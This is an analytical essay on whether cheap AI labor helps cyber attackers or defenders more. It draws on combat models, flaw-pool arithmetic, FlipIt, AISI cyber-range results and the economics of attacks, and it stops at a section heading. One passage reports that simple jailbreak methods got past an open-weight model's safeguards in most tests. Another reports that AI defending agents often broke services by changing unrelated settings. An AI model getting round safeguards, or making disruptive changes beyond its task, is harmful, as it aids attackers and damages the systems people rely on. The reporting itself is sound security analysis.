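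The search has required a lot of human labor, even with AI doing much of the work. More than 100 people contributed code to the spring effort. By November, 27% of Firefox's engineering work went into fixing security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Mozilla got free access to advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and most projects have neither that access nor a hundred programmers to spare.

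Even after a complete search, defenders would have to keep looking for flaws, because programmers keep changing the code. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) argues that defenders cannot simply exhaust the flaws in software in continuous use, since new features, updates to borrowed code and changed settings all bring in new ones. Mozilla warned in a footnote to its spring announcement that AI could help programmers write code so complex that bugs accumulate faster than anyone finds them. In May, Mozilla's staff planned to have AI check each change as programmers submitted it. That would take much less work than searching the whole browser again, but the checks would have to catch new flaws at least as fast as AI-assisted programmers produced them.

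## What happens when both sides keep multiplying and adapting?

Anderson's example covers one year of searching, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula covers one round, but real contests continue for years. Programmers add new flaws, attackers who lose access to a computer break in again, and each side can keep buying more AI copies. Mathematical models of such contests differ on how much a lead in numbers helps.

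### Lanchester's square law

One of the oldest models gives numbers the most weight. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, described two armies that shoot at each other from a distance. If n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the armies, and c₁ and c₂ measure how effective each soldier is, their losses follow two equations:

dn₁/dt = −c₂n₂

dn₂/dt = −c₁n₁

Lanchester considered two armies equally strong if both lose the same proportion of their soldiers in the same time. Thayer Watkins of San José State University shows that this happens when c₁n₁² = c₂n₂², where n is the number of soldiers in each army and c is how effective each soldier is. An army's strength is therefore cn². The number is squared because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more soldiers. An army with ten times as many soldiers is an even match for one whose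 soldiers are each a hundred times as effective.

In hand-to-hand combat, only the soldiers next to an enemy can fight, so an army's strength is proportional to its size. *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) compares an army of 500 with two armies of 250. If the 500 fought the two smaller armies in turn, hand to hand, they could only expect to draw. With guns, they would have 433 soldiers left after beating the first army and 354 after beating the second.

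The Strategist's *Geek of the week* applies Lanchester's square law to the RAND Corporation's simulations of an air war over Taiwan. American and Taiwanese aircraft were 4.7 times as effective as Chinese ones on average, but China flew about 3.7 times as many missions on the first day and won many of the simulations. The law squares the advantage in numbers, and the square of 3.7 is almost 14, which outweighs the 4.7-fold advantage in quality.

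*Now all roads lead to France and heavy is the tread* (2018) explains that the square law assumes each unit can fire at any unit on the other side. Computer security doesn't meet that assumption, since a hospital's security staff can't help a bank across the country that is under attack. Defenders who outnumber attackers 1,000 to 1 therefore don't have a million times the strength, as they would if the law held across all organizations. The law magnifies the lead of whichever side has more people in a given attack, so ten attackers who pick an organization with a single defender are a hundred times as strong as she is.

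Computer security also lacks the combat losses that produce Lanchester's square law. A soldier who is shot stops shooting, but an attacker who fails to break into a hospital can usually try another one the same day. If a defender blocks an AI copy, its owner can start a new one. A large cloud company comes closest to meeting Lanchester's conditions because it can send its AI agents to whichever customer is under attack and close accounts that attackers use, but it rarely puts the attackers themselves out of action.

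### A pool of flaws that refills

The search for software flaws is more like a bathtub with the tap running. The following model is an invented illustration. Programmers add b new flaws a month, defenders remove a fraction d of the existing flaws each month, and attackers find a fraction a of them. The pool stops growing when defenders remove flaws as fast as programmers add them, which happens at b/d flaws. Attackers find about ab/d of these a month, and each remains useful for 1/d months on average before defenders remove it. The number of zero-days that attackers hold is therefore about

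(ab/d) × (1/d) = ab/d².

If b is 100, d is 0.5 and a is 0.005, the software has 200 flaws. Attackers find one a month and can use each for two months, so they hold two at a time.

| What changes | Flaws in the software | Found by attackers per month | Zero-days attackers hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 1 | 2 |
| Both sides work 10 times as fast | 20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Only attackers work 10 times as fast | 200 | 10 | 20 |
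| Attackers 10 times as fast, defenders twice as fast | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Both sides 10 times as fast, with 10 times as many new flaws | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| Only attackers 10 times as fast, with 10 times as many new flaws | 2,000 | 100 | 200 |

When defenders work ten times as fast, d becomes 5, so a flaw lasts a fifth of a month, or about six days. The formula slightly overcounts because attackers sometimes find a flaw they already have. The exact figure in the third row is 18.

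Removing flaws faster helps defenders in two ways, because it leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find and shortens the useful life of each one. If attackers become 100 times as fast, defenders therefore need to become only ten times as fast to keep the number of zero-days from rising. But if AI-written code also brings 100 times as many new flaws, defenders need to become 100 times as fast too.

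Unlike Anderson's example, this model has no early stage in which more effort by both sides helps attackers, because it describes the pool after it has settled. Brian found only 1% of the bugs in a year, and at that rate the pool would take roughly a century to settle. An old program that nobody has searched thoroughly could therefore go through that dangerous early stage before its pool settles.

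The rate d also depends on how quickly people write and install patches. If AI makes both sides search ten times as fast but makes patching only twice as fast, the fourth row applies, and attackers end up with more than they started with.

### FlipIt

Attackers who break into a computer can keep using it until someone removes them. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which two players compete to control a resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by paying for a move. The defender moves by changing the password or reinstalling the server, and the attacker moves by stealing the password or breaking in again. Neither player knows who is in control until they move.

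In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals and choose their starting times at random. The slower player then controls the resource for this share of the time:

slower player's rate / (2 × faster player's rate)

Suppose a defender resets a server every 30 days and an attacker breaks in every 60. Each break-in falls at a random point between two resets, so the attacker has control for an average of 15 days out of every 60, or 25% of the time. If AI lets him break in every 3 days, the defender keeps control for an average of only 1.5 days after each reset, or 5% of the time, and the attacker has it for the other 95%. To get him back down to 25%, the defender would have to reset the server every 36 hours.

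These shares depend only on the ratio of the two speeds. If both players become ten times as fast, the attacker in the first example still has control 25% of the time, but in stretches of a day and a half instead of 15 days. Shorter stretches might frustrate a spy who is waiting for a particular message, but they make no difference to a thief who can copy a customer database in an hour. The share of time in control is therefore a poor measure of the harm the thief does.

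How often each player moves depends on what a move costs. Van Dijk and colleagues subtract each player's spending from the value of the time in control, and look for a pair of rates that neither player would want to change. When the defender's moves are cheaper, the attacker's share of control is half the ratio of the defender's cost per move to the attacker's. If AI makes moves ten times cheaper for both players, they move ten times as often, spend as much as before and keep the same shares of control.

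A defender can also reset the server often enough that the attacker does best to give up. Suppose a break-in is worth the effort only if it gives him more than 20 days of control. If she resets the server every 39 days and he doesn't know when, he gets at most 19.5 days per break-in on average, so attacking isn't worthwhile. But if AI cuts the effort by 90%, he needs only a little over two days, and she has to reset the server more often than every four days. An attacker who learns her schedule can also break in right after each reset and keep control almost until the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend irregular timing against such attackers, and systems that are easy to reset.

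FlipIt does not model the number of people on either side, so thousands of defenders at other organizations help this defender only if they make her resets take fewer resources or the attacker's break-ins take more. The basic game also assumes that every move succeeds immediately. *FlipThem* describes later versions in which break-ins take time or players can check who is in control before moving. Slow break-ins should favor a defender who resets the server often enough to interrupt them.

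### Two models of AI-assisted arms races

Two models from the summer of 2026 describe how attack and defense change over time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, considers an attacker whose capability grows steadily. The defender can pay to detect attacks, or can permanently remove something an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe, such as a login that can destroy records.

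Detection has to keep up with the attacker, so its cost rises with the attacker's capability. In Nagaraj and Lee's numerical example, its total cost in today's money is 0.5/(0.10 − g), where g is the attacker's growth rate per period and 0.10 is the discount rate. The cost is 5 if the attacker doesn't improve and 50 if the attacker improves by 9% per period, and it grows without limit as g approaches 10%. Removing the dangerous login costs 2 in every case. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that faster progress in AI strengthens the case for prevention.

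Much of this conclusion follows from the model's assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee define removal as a single act that works against every future attacker, and they assume that the defender needs detection capacity in proportion to the attacker's capability. They also assume that detection has no effect on irreversible harm. They acknowledge the first assumption, and they warn that the two costs serve different purposes, since detection limits reversible harm while removal prevents irreversible harm. Their model also holds the price of detection constant. If cheap AI labor lowered that price as fast as attackers improved, the cost of keeping up would not grow.

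Nagaraj and Lee also consider prevention that only reduces the danger and has to be built up gradually:

dA/dt = A(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = s − ξA

A is the attacker's capability and P is the amount of prevention. Without prevention, capability grows at rate μ and decays at rate δ. The parameter θ measures how strongly prevention slows that growth. The defender adds prevention at a constant rate s, and each unit of the attacker's capability undoes some of it, at rate ξ, by opening new ways to attack.

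With the values that Nagaraj and Lee chose, the two sides balance when A is 0.6 and P is 1.61. If the attacker starts below 0.6 and the defender above 1.61, the danger shrinks toward zero. If the attacker starts above 0.6 and the defender below 1.61, the attacker's capability grows without limit. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, so two contests that start almost alike can end in opposite ways if they fall on different sides of it.

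This result also assumes that the defender adds prevention at a constant pace, however good AI becomes, while the attacker's capability can grow exponentially. Nagaraj and Lee list the defender's constant pace among the model's limitations. The model also has only one attacker and one defender, and neither changes strategy in response to the other. It therefore shows how a defender who doesn't speed up can lose to an attacker who does, but not who wins when both multiply their labor.

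Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, do include a population. Each player chooses whether to attack others and whether to pay for defense, and players tend to copy those who do better. Attacking a defended player stops being profitable when

p > 1 − c/b,

where p is the probability that the defense works, c is the cost of an attack and b is the attacker's gain from a success. If an attack costs a fifth of what a success brings in, defenses must stop more than 80% of attacks. If AI makes attacks ten times cheaper, they must stop more than 98%. As Bashir and colleagues acknowledge, this condition follows directly from the payoffs they chose. It is still useful because it doesn't depend on how many defenders there are.

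Bashir and colleagues' main finding comes from comparing two simulations. When any player could meet any other, attackers and defenders coexisted under a wide range of conditions. When players occupied a grid and met only their four neighbors, defenders formed clusters, and players who defended without attacking took over under many more conditions. They conclude that organizing defense locally could make networks safer without extra rewards for defending.

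But the payoffs have a reward for defense built in. If nobody attacks them, a defended player receives a benefit for not being breached, while an undefended player receives nothing, even though it wasn't breached either. With the values behind the main comparison, the defended player gains 0.6 after subtracting the cost of protection. Defenders surrounded by other defenders therefore do well by assumption. The mixed population also had only 100 players, while the grid had 10,000. Chance has more influence in a small population, so the grid may not explain the whole difference.

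The grid also represents the Internet poorly, because a criminal online can reach organizations anywhere in the world. And the number of players is fixed, so an attacker can't make a thousand copies of himself.

### Does the balance ever change?

The history of technology may be more reassuring than these models. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Maxwell Tabarrok, 2023) argues that the balance between attackers and defenders has stayed about the same through enormous technological changes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the world. The share of people killed in war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, even though armies moved from swords to airstrikes. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok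 concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

He tentatively suggested that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker must protect his own computers, so a technology that makes attacking easier creates problems for attackers too.

This explanation works better for governments than for criminals. A country that attacks another's power grid has its own grid to lose. A ransomware gang mostly has to protect its money, its members' identities and some rented servers, which is far less than its victims do. Wei Dai noted in a reply to Tabarrok that someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease isn't a defender at all.

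A follow-up essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that people adapt, and that a greater threat justifies spending more to stop it. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, navies would buy any countermeasure that cost less than the carriers were worth.

Adaptation protects people at risk only if a countermeasure exists and they can afford it and buy it in time. A navy can probably manage that more easily than a small hospital with old software. Even successful adaptation can take a lot of labor, as Mozilla's growing security work on Firefox shows.

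Other replies questioned whether Tabarrok had measured the balance at all. Ben Stewart pointed out that castles favored defenders until cannons made them vulnerable, and that war deaths depend on much besides technology. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* argued that people put valuable things online only when they can mostly defend them. Encryption has become much harder to break since the Second World War, which helped make online shopping possible. Without that improvement, there would be less online to steal, and attacks might still affect only a small share of it, so losses can stay stable even when the balance changes a lot.

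Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that there is no single balance, because the cost of attacking relative to defending depends on who is fighting and what the attacker wants. For example, spam filters could improve while small companies became easier to rob, and an average across both would barely change.

Even if the balance always recovers, great harm can happen first. Tabarrok's graph of war deaths uses a logarithmic scale, on which each step up means ten times as many deaths, so a rise that looks modest can be a hundredfold increase. Several readers objected that the past six centuries can't include a disaster that ended civilization, since nobody would be around to draw the graph.

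Another commenter, finm, wondered whether speed alone could give attackers an advantage. If AI sped up attack and defense equally, neither side would gain. But if part of defense still had to wait for a person, a delay that used to be harmless could start to matter. He wasn't sure he believed this, and Tabarrok's historical examples can't settle it, because nearly all of those attacks also happened at human speed.

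## Which side gains more from running more AI copies?

In models of arms races, labor is usually uniform, so ten times as many hours always find more flaws or allow more moves. But a thousand copies of one AI model share the same abilities and may all fail at the same step, in which case the side with the better model wins even if it runs fewer copies. If extra copies do keep making progress, the side that can pay for more of them has the advantage.

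### Security as proof of work

Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies use proof of work, in which computers compete to solve a puzzle by guessing. Cleverness doesn't help, so whoever makes the most guesses wins most often. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argued that computer security had become similar, because to protect a system, its owner must spend more AI tokens looking for exploits than attackers will.

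Breunig's evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had built a simulated company network in which an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each AI attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when its tokens ran out. Breunig's argument depends on this, because the bigger spender wins only if more tokens keep bringing more progress.

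Breunig's estimate of $12,500 per attempt was much too high. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) explains that Breunig priced every token as if the model had written it, at $125 per million, although Anthropic charged only $25 per million for text the model read. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* later reported that a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. That is less than a dollar per million tokens, presumably because an agent rereads the same material at every step and companies give a large discount for rereading. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus, so an attempt probably cost around $425.

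Breunig had expected prices to fall and thought his argument would still hold, because cheaper tokens help both sides. A defender still has to outspend the attacker, whose spending depends on what a successful exploit is worth. This seems right, but many more people can afford an attack that costs $425 than one that costs $12,500.

He also made a version of Lohn's sharing argument, with tokens in place of people. Companies that depend on the same open-source program can each pay to check it, and together they may protect it better than any of them could protect its own private version. But a widely used program is also a more valuable target, so attackers will spend more on attacking it.

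### What repetition buys

If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7ᵏ.

| Number of attempts | 30% chance each time | 10% chance each time | No chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 66% | 27% | 0% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 96% | 0% |

An attacker running ten copies of Mythos Preview would therefore almost certainly take over the simulated network, for a little over $4,000. But nobody was defending that network, and a failed attempt had no consequences.

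Suppose instead that half of the failed attempts alert the defender, who then locks the attacker out for good. Each attempt now has a 30% chance of success, a 35% chance of getting the attacker locked out and a 35% chance of changing nothing. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding can't exceed 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or 46%, no matter how many attempts it makes. If the defender notices 90% of failures, the limit falls to 32%, compared with 30% for a single attempt. Reliable detection therefore removes nearly all the benefit of repeated attempts against one organization, although the attacker can still send the other copies elsewhere.

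### A model that cannot see the flaw

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, replied that proof of work is the wrong comparison. Enough guesses will always solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but a model examining a program has a limited number of meaningfully different ideas to try. Once it has tried them all, more runs don't help, and what it can find is limited by its intelligence.

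He cited a bug in OpenBSD that arises only when several weaknesses combine. In his view, a weak model could run forever without understanding how those weaknesses combine. When he tested weak models, they sometimes named one of the weaknesses, but only because the code resembled other faulty code. He found that somewhat stronger models were less likely to report a problem there, because they made fewer false claims but still couldn't understand the real bug. He concluded that better models, and earlier access to them, will decide who wins.

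To see what this would mean for a contest, suppose a program has 100 flaws. A weak model can recognize 50 of them, and a strong model can recognize those 50 and 40 more. Each run has a 20% chance of finding any given flaw that the model can recognize.

| Runs | Flaws the weak model finds | Flaws the strong model finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 45 | 80 |
| 100 | 50 | 90 |

If the defender runs the weak model 100 times and the attacker runs the strong model once, the attacker still finds about eight flaws that the defender's model could never find. If they trade models, the attacker can run the weak model a million times and will almost certainly find nothing the defender hasn't already found. The number of copies hardly matters in this second case, though it matters a great deal when both sides have the same model.

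### How much quality can quantity replace?

The institute has since tested more models on the same network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished twice as often as the first, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and published the results in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

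| Model | Attempts that finished | Average step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, April version | 2 of 10 | not given |
| Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best closed models as of July | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The results for Kimi K3 fit Breunig's argument fairly well. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, ten of them have a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the best closed models. So ten copies of the weaker model could replace one copy of the stronger. This ratio is very rough, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

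GLM-5.2 looks more like Sanfilippo's weak model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled with tokens left. AISI cautions that it may have stalled because it had trouble staying on track through a long task, not because it lacks hacking ability. An attacker might be able to fix the first problem with better supporting software.

Kimi K3 also hit a limit on harder tasks. In a test based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, the most capable closed models gained the highest level of control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On the most difficult of the security company Irregular's own tasks, the model did relevant research but never reached a verified success (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

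Even so, no successes in 41 attempts doesn't prove that the chance of success is zero. A model with a 7% chance per attempt would fail all 41 about one time in 20, and an attacker who ran it 32 times would have a 90% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can run thousands of copies may succeed at tasks where a model scored zero in a small test.

Better models also seem to benefit more from extra tokens. The institute measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time. Crosley reports that this length grew about 60% faster when models could use 50 million tokens per task than when they could use 2.5 million. If so, having the better model and running more copies of it make each other more valuable.

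Sanfilippo is probably right that repetition can't make up for a missing ability. But Breunig's argument holds for any task a model sometimes completes, and the number of such tasks is growing quickly. The improvement in Mythos Preview between April and May was worth about two and a half attempts with the older version. Kimi K3 finished a network that no model had finished before April.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

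A test on a simulated network must include defenders to show which side benefits more from AI. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 exercises in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. Two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team ran two Claude Sonnet 4 agents, one to protect its own computer and one to break into the other team's. Each exercise lasted 15 minutes, and together they produced 46 results for each role.

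| Result | Number out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained entry | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also prevented every intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

In tests by Balassone and colleagues, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers by the easiest standard, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But defending agents often disrupted services by changing settings that had nothing to do with a flaw. When defenders were required to keep services running, the two sides did about equally well. By the strictest standard, attackers were ahead, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance. The data were also compatible with attackers leading by almost 30 percentage points, so they don't show that the sides were equal.

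The strictest standard makes defense look worse than it was. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 computers, but most of the other 33 didn't count as successful defenses because the defender had fixed nothing or had interrupted a service. A hospital would care about an interrupted service, but it wouldn't mind that its defender had fixed nothing if nobody got in.

Other features of the exercises favored the defenders. They had full control of their own machines from the start, while the attackers received only an address. Fifteen minutes was also too short for many multi-stage attacks. Both sides used Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025 and is much weaker than the agents available now.

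The experiment also doesn't show what happens when the number of copies grows, since there was always one attacking agent for each defending agent. Ten attacking agents need only one success among them, but their chances aren't independent, because repairing one flaw stops every agent that depends on it. Adding defending agents might help less than it seems if several of them edit the same computer and break its services.

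Crosley describes a July 2026 test in which the institute had an AI agent attack a copy of its own research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. The agent found a five-step route through the platform for under £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of its activity, while a more advanced one identified some of it as unusual. This was a single exercise, but if many organizations have only the basic kind of alarm, attackers can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing.

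### Counting copies on each side

Published prices and usage figures allow a rough estimate of how many copies each side could run. Suppose one copy uses 100 million tokens a day, the limit for one attempt on the institute's network. With GLM-5.2, that costs an estimated $46 a day per copy. The ten attackers from the opening example, with 1,000 agents each, would together spend $460,000 a day. A gang with $10 million could keep this up for about three weeks.

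Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for paying customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That is twice what OpenAI processed for software developers at the end of March.

| Who | Copies running at once |
|---|---|
| Group that spends $100,000 in three weeks | about 100 |
| Gang that spends $10 million in three weeks | about 10,000 |
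| OpenAI's service for developers, March 2026 | about 200,000 |
| Fireworks, August 2026 | about 400,000 |

A single hosting company could therefore run 40 times as many copies as a very rich gang. This estimate is rough, because tokens from different models require different amounts of computing, and few agents use exactly 100 million tokens a day. A gang could run more copies by choosing a cheaper model. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, which costs $1.19 per 100 million tokens, 10,000 copies would cost about $12,000 a day. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on the institute's network, so those copies would be less capable.

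The conclusion is similar for someone who rents the chips directly. Crosley cites a job that used 2,200 hours of chip time and cost about $4,400, or $2 an hour. At that price, $10 million rents about 570 chips for a year. A data center with 100,000 chips has 175 times as many, and several AI companies have data centers at least that large.

Criminals can also steal computing power, as spammers did with botnets, but it is harder to run a capable AI model on hijacked home computers. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even at one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes of memory, at least ten times what most home computers have. A thief would do better to break into a company's cloud account and run copies there until the company noticed the charges.

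Governments have much more computing power than gangs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the Chinese government used much of China's share for hacking, the United States would have about seven times as much capacity as its attacker, compared with thousands of times as much as any gang. The amount of new capacity is doubling every nine months.

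### Capacity that nobody has assigned to defense

Fireworks' customers mostly use its computers to write software and do other ordinary work. If less than 2.5% of its 400,000 copies were protecting somebody, the gang's 10,000 copies would outnumber them. Hosting companies also sell to almost anyone who pays, so attackers could rent the same machines.

Suppose defenders did devote 1% of the world's security spending, forecast at $247.5 billion for 2026, to AI copies. They could run about 147,000 copies of GLM-5.2 all year. A gang that spent $10 million could run about 600, so defenders would have nearly 250 times as many. But Malone counted 5.7 million firms in the United States alone. If defenders divided the copies' time equally among those firms, each would have one copy for about nine days a year, and firms elsewhere would have none. The gang could use all 600 of its copies against the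 same firm on any day.

Dividing the copies equally is too pessimistic where firms use the same software, since a flaw found once can be fixed for all of them. It is more realistic for the parts of a system unique to one firm, such as its passwords, settings and old programs it never replaced. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank (2026) expects such weaknesses to persist at small-town electric cooperatives and many similar organizations. He thinks better protection for the largest companies will not "trickle down" and that tens of thousands of systems will stay unpatched for years.

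Willison (2026) takes Breunig's argument to mean that there is a strong economic incentive to spend as much as possible on security reviews, but that incentive is weak for the trailing-edge organizations that Murphy and Stone described.

Defenders may be shorter of expert judgment than of tokens. The institute spent less than £1,000 on tokens for the whole project in which it attacked its own platform. But when AI reviewed the platform's code, the institute's most experienced engineers had to pick out the important reports. An attacker needs less of this judgment, because trying an exploit shows whether it works.

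### A head start for defenders

If better models matter more than extra copies, developers can help defenders by giving them the best models first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI also requires organizations to register before using its models with the greatest hacking ability. In June it made one of these, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less likely to refuse requests (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

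The head start lasts until attackers get a model of similar quality that they can use freely, which usually means an open-weight one. Researchers have estimated this delay in several ways:

- In July, AISI found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.
- CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February.
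- The research group Epoch AI put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, explains. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on its scale, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April.
- For AI ability in general, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a gap of 93 days on December 3.

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests, and Epoch AI bases its scores for some models on only a few tests. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's measure, slightly above GLM-5.3. The two were close at building complete exploits, the task that worried people most. Crosley cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

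What defenders gain from such a lead depends on how fast they work during it. Suppose that each month they find and fix a constant share of the flaws that the new model can find, and that programmers add none. This is what remains when attackers get an equally good model:

| Fixed each month | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% | 35% |
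| 20% | 41% | 21% | 11% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Defenders who fix half of the remaining flaws each month have about 6% of them left after four months, while those who fix 10% each month still have about half after seven. The first row applies to every organization outside the program whose software no one in the program is checking.

Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter lead with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14 and held back the files for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At a rate of 20% a month, defenders would fix about a tenth of the flaws in two weeks.

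Z.ai defended its release with a version of the argument from numbers. According to Baptista and Chen, the company said that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just the few companies that control closed models. Such access would move some organizations out of the first row of the table. But attackers get the same model at the same time, so the newly equipped defenders get no head start.

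Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the spread of open-weight models has made the dispute about restricting closed ones irrelevant. That is true of any one closed model after a few months, but developers keep improving their closed models, and by October the best had reached 171 on Epoch AI's scale. If the gap stays the same size, defenders can always search with a model that is half a year ahead of the attackers'. In the example with 100 flaws, defenders would have the strong model, and the attackers' extra copies would mostly rediscover flaws that defenders already knew about.

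That assumes attackers can't use the closed models. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, and determined attackers may use methods its staff didn't try. A government could also steal a closed model or train its own.

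Defenders also need to use their head start to fix flaws. In October 2026, about two months after GLM-5.3's release, a wave of critical vulnerabilities became public and strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees this partly as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now trying to repair the Internet's software. The disclosures suggest that many serious flaws remained when the head start ended, but they don't show that attackers are winning, because defenders publish flaws to get them fixed.

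A better model also does little for an organization with flaws that everybody's models can find. If a small company runs a program with a well-known, years-old vulnerability, attackers don't need the best model to break in, and they can afford to run many copies of a cheap one.

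## Does cheap AI labor expose targets that were not worth a hacker's time?

Murphy and Stone suggested that many badly protected companies had escaped attack because skilled attackers were too scarce to bother with them. Ordinary people who took no precautions were protected in the same way. This protection depended on the price of labor, which AI has reduced.

### Why most careless people escaped

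Around 2010, 90% of the people in one survey reused passwords across accounts, yet by most estimates fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain the gap. A criminal who attacks strangers for money needs the whole campaign to pay, and it isn't enough that some victims are easy. He makes a profit only if

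(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) > C.

Here n is the number of people the attacker targets, p₁ is the chance that the first of them falls victim, and G₁ is what he can take from that person. s is the chance that a bank or another service stops the theft, and C is the cost of attacking all n people.

Their example is a thief who guesses that people use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of people do, 1% have a dog whose name a program can find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program can find. If these are independent, the thief gets into one account for every million people he tries. If that account holds $100, his average gain is a hundredth of a cent per person. Because the trick is simple, he may also have to share the $100 with 99 other thieves.

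AI doesn't make this attack profitable. Even rewording a spam message with a language model cost 0.17 cents in the experiments on spam filters, which is 17 times the average gain from a dog's name.

People who use their dog's name as a password are safe because the thief can't tell who they are, and checking everyone else to find them would cost more than their accounts are worth. The defenders' numbers helped in this case, because careful users made the average victim unprofitable and so protected careless users without sharing anything with them.

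*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes attacks that take hardly any more work as the number of victims grows, such as mass phishing, from targeted attacks, which take work for each victim. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, and most people never face one. Because she reaches so few, she has to pick victims who are worth more than average and be able to tell who they are.

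Herley later argued in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that even if there were two million attackers, two billion Internet users would outnumber them 1,000 to 1, so most users could not have an attacker studying their particular weaknesses. If each attacker had a thousand AI agents, there would be as many agents as users, as in the example of ten attackers and 10,000 defenders.

### A $2,000 target

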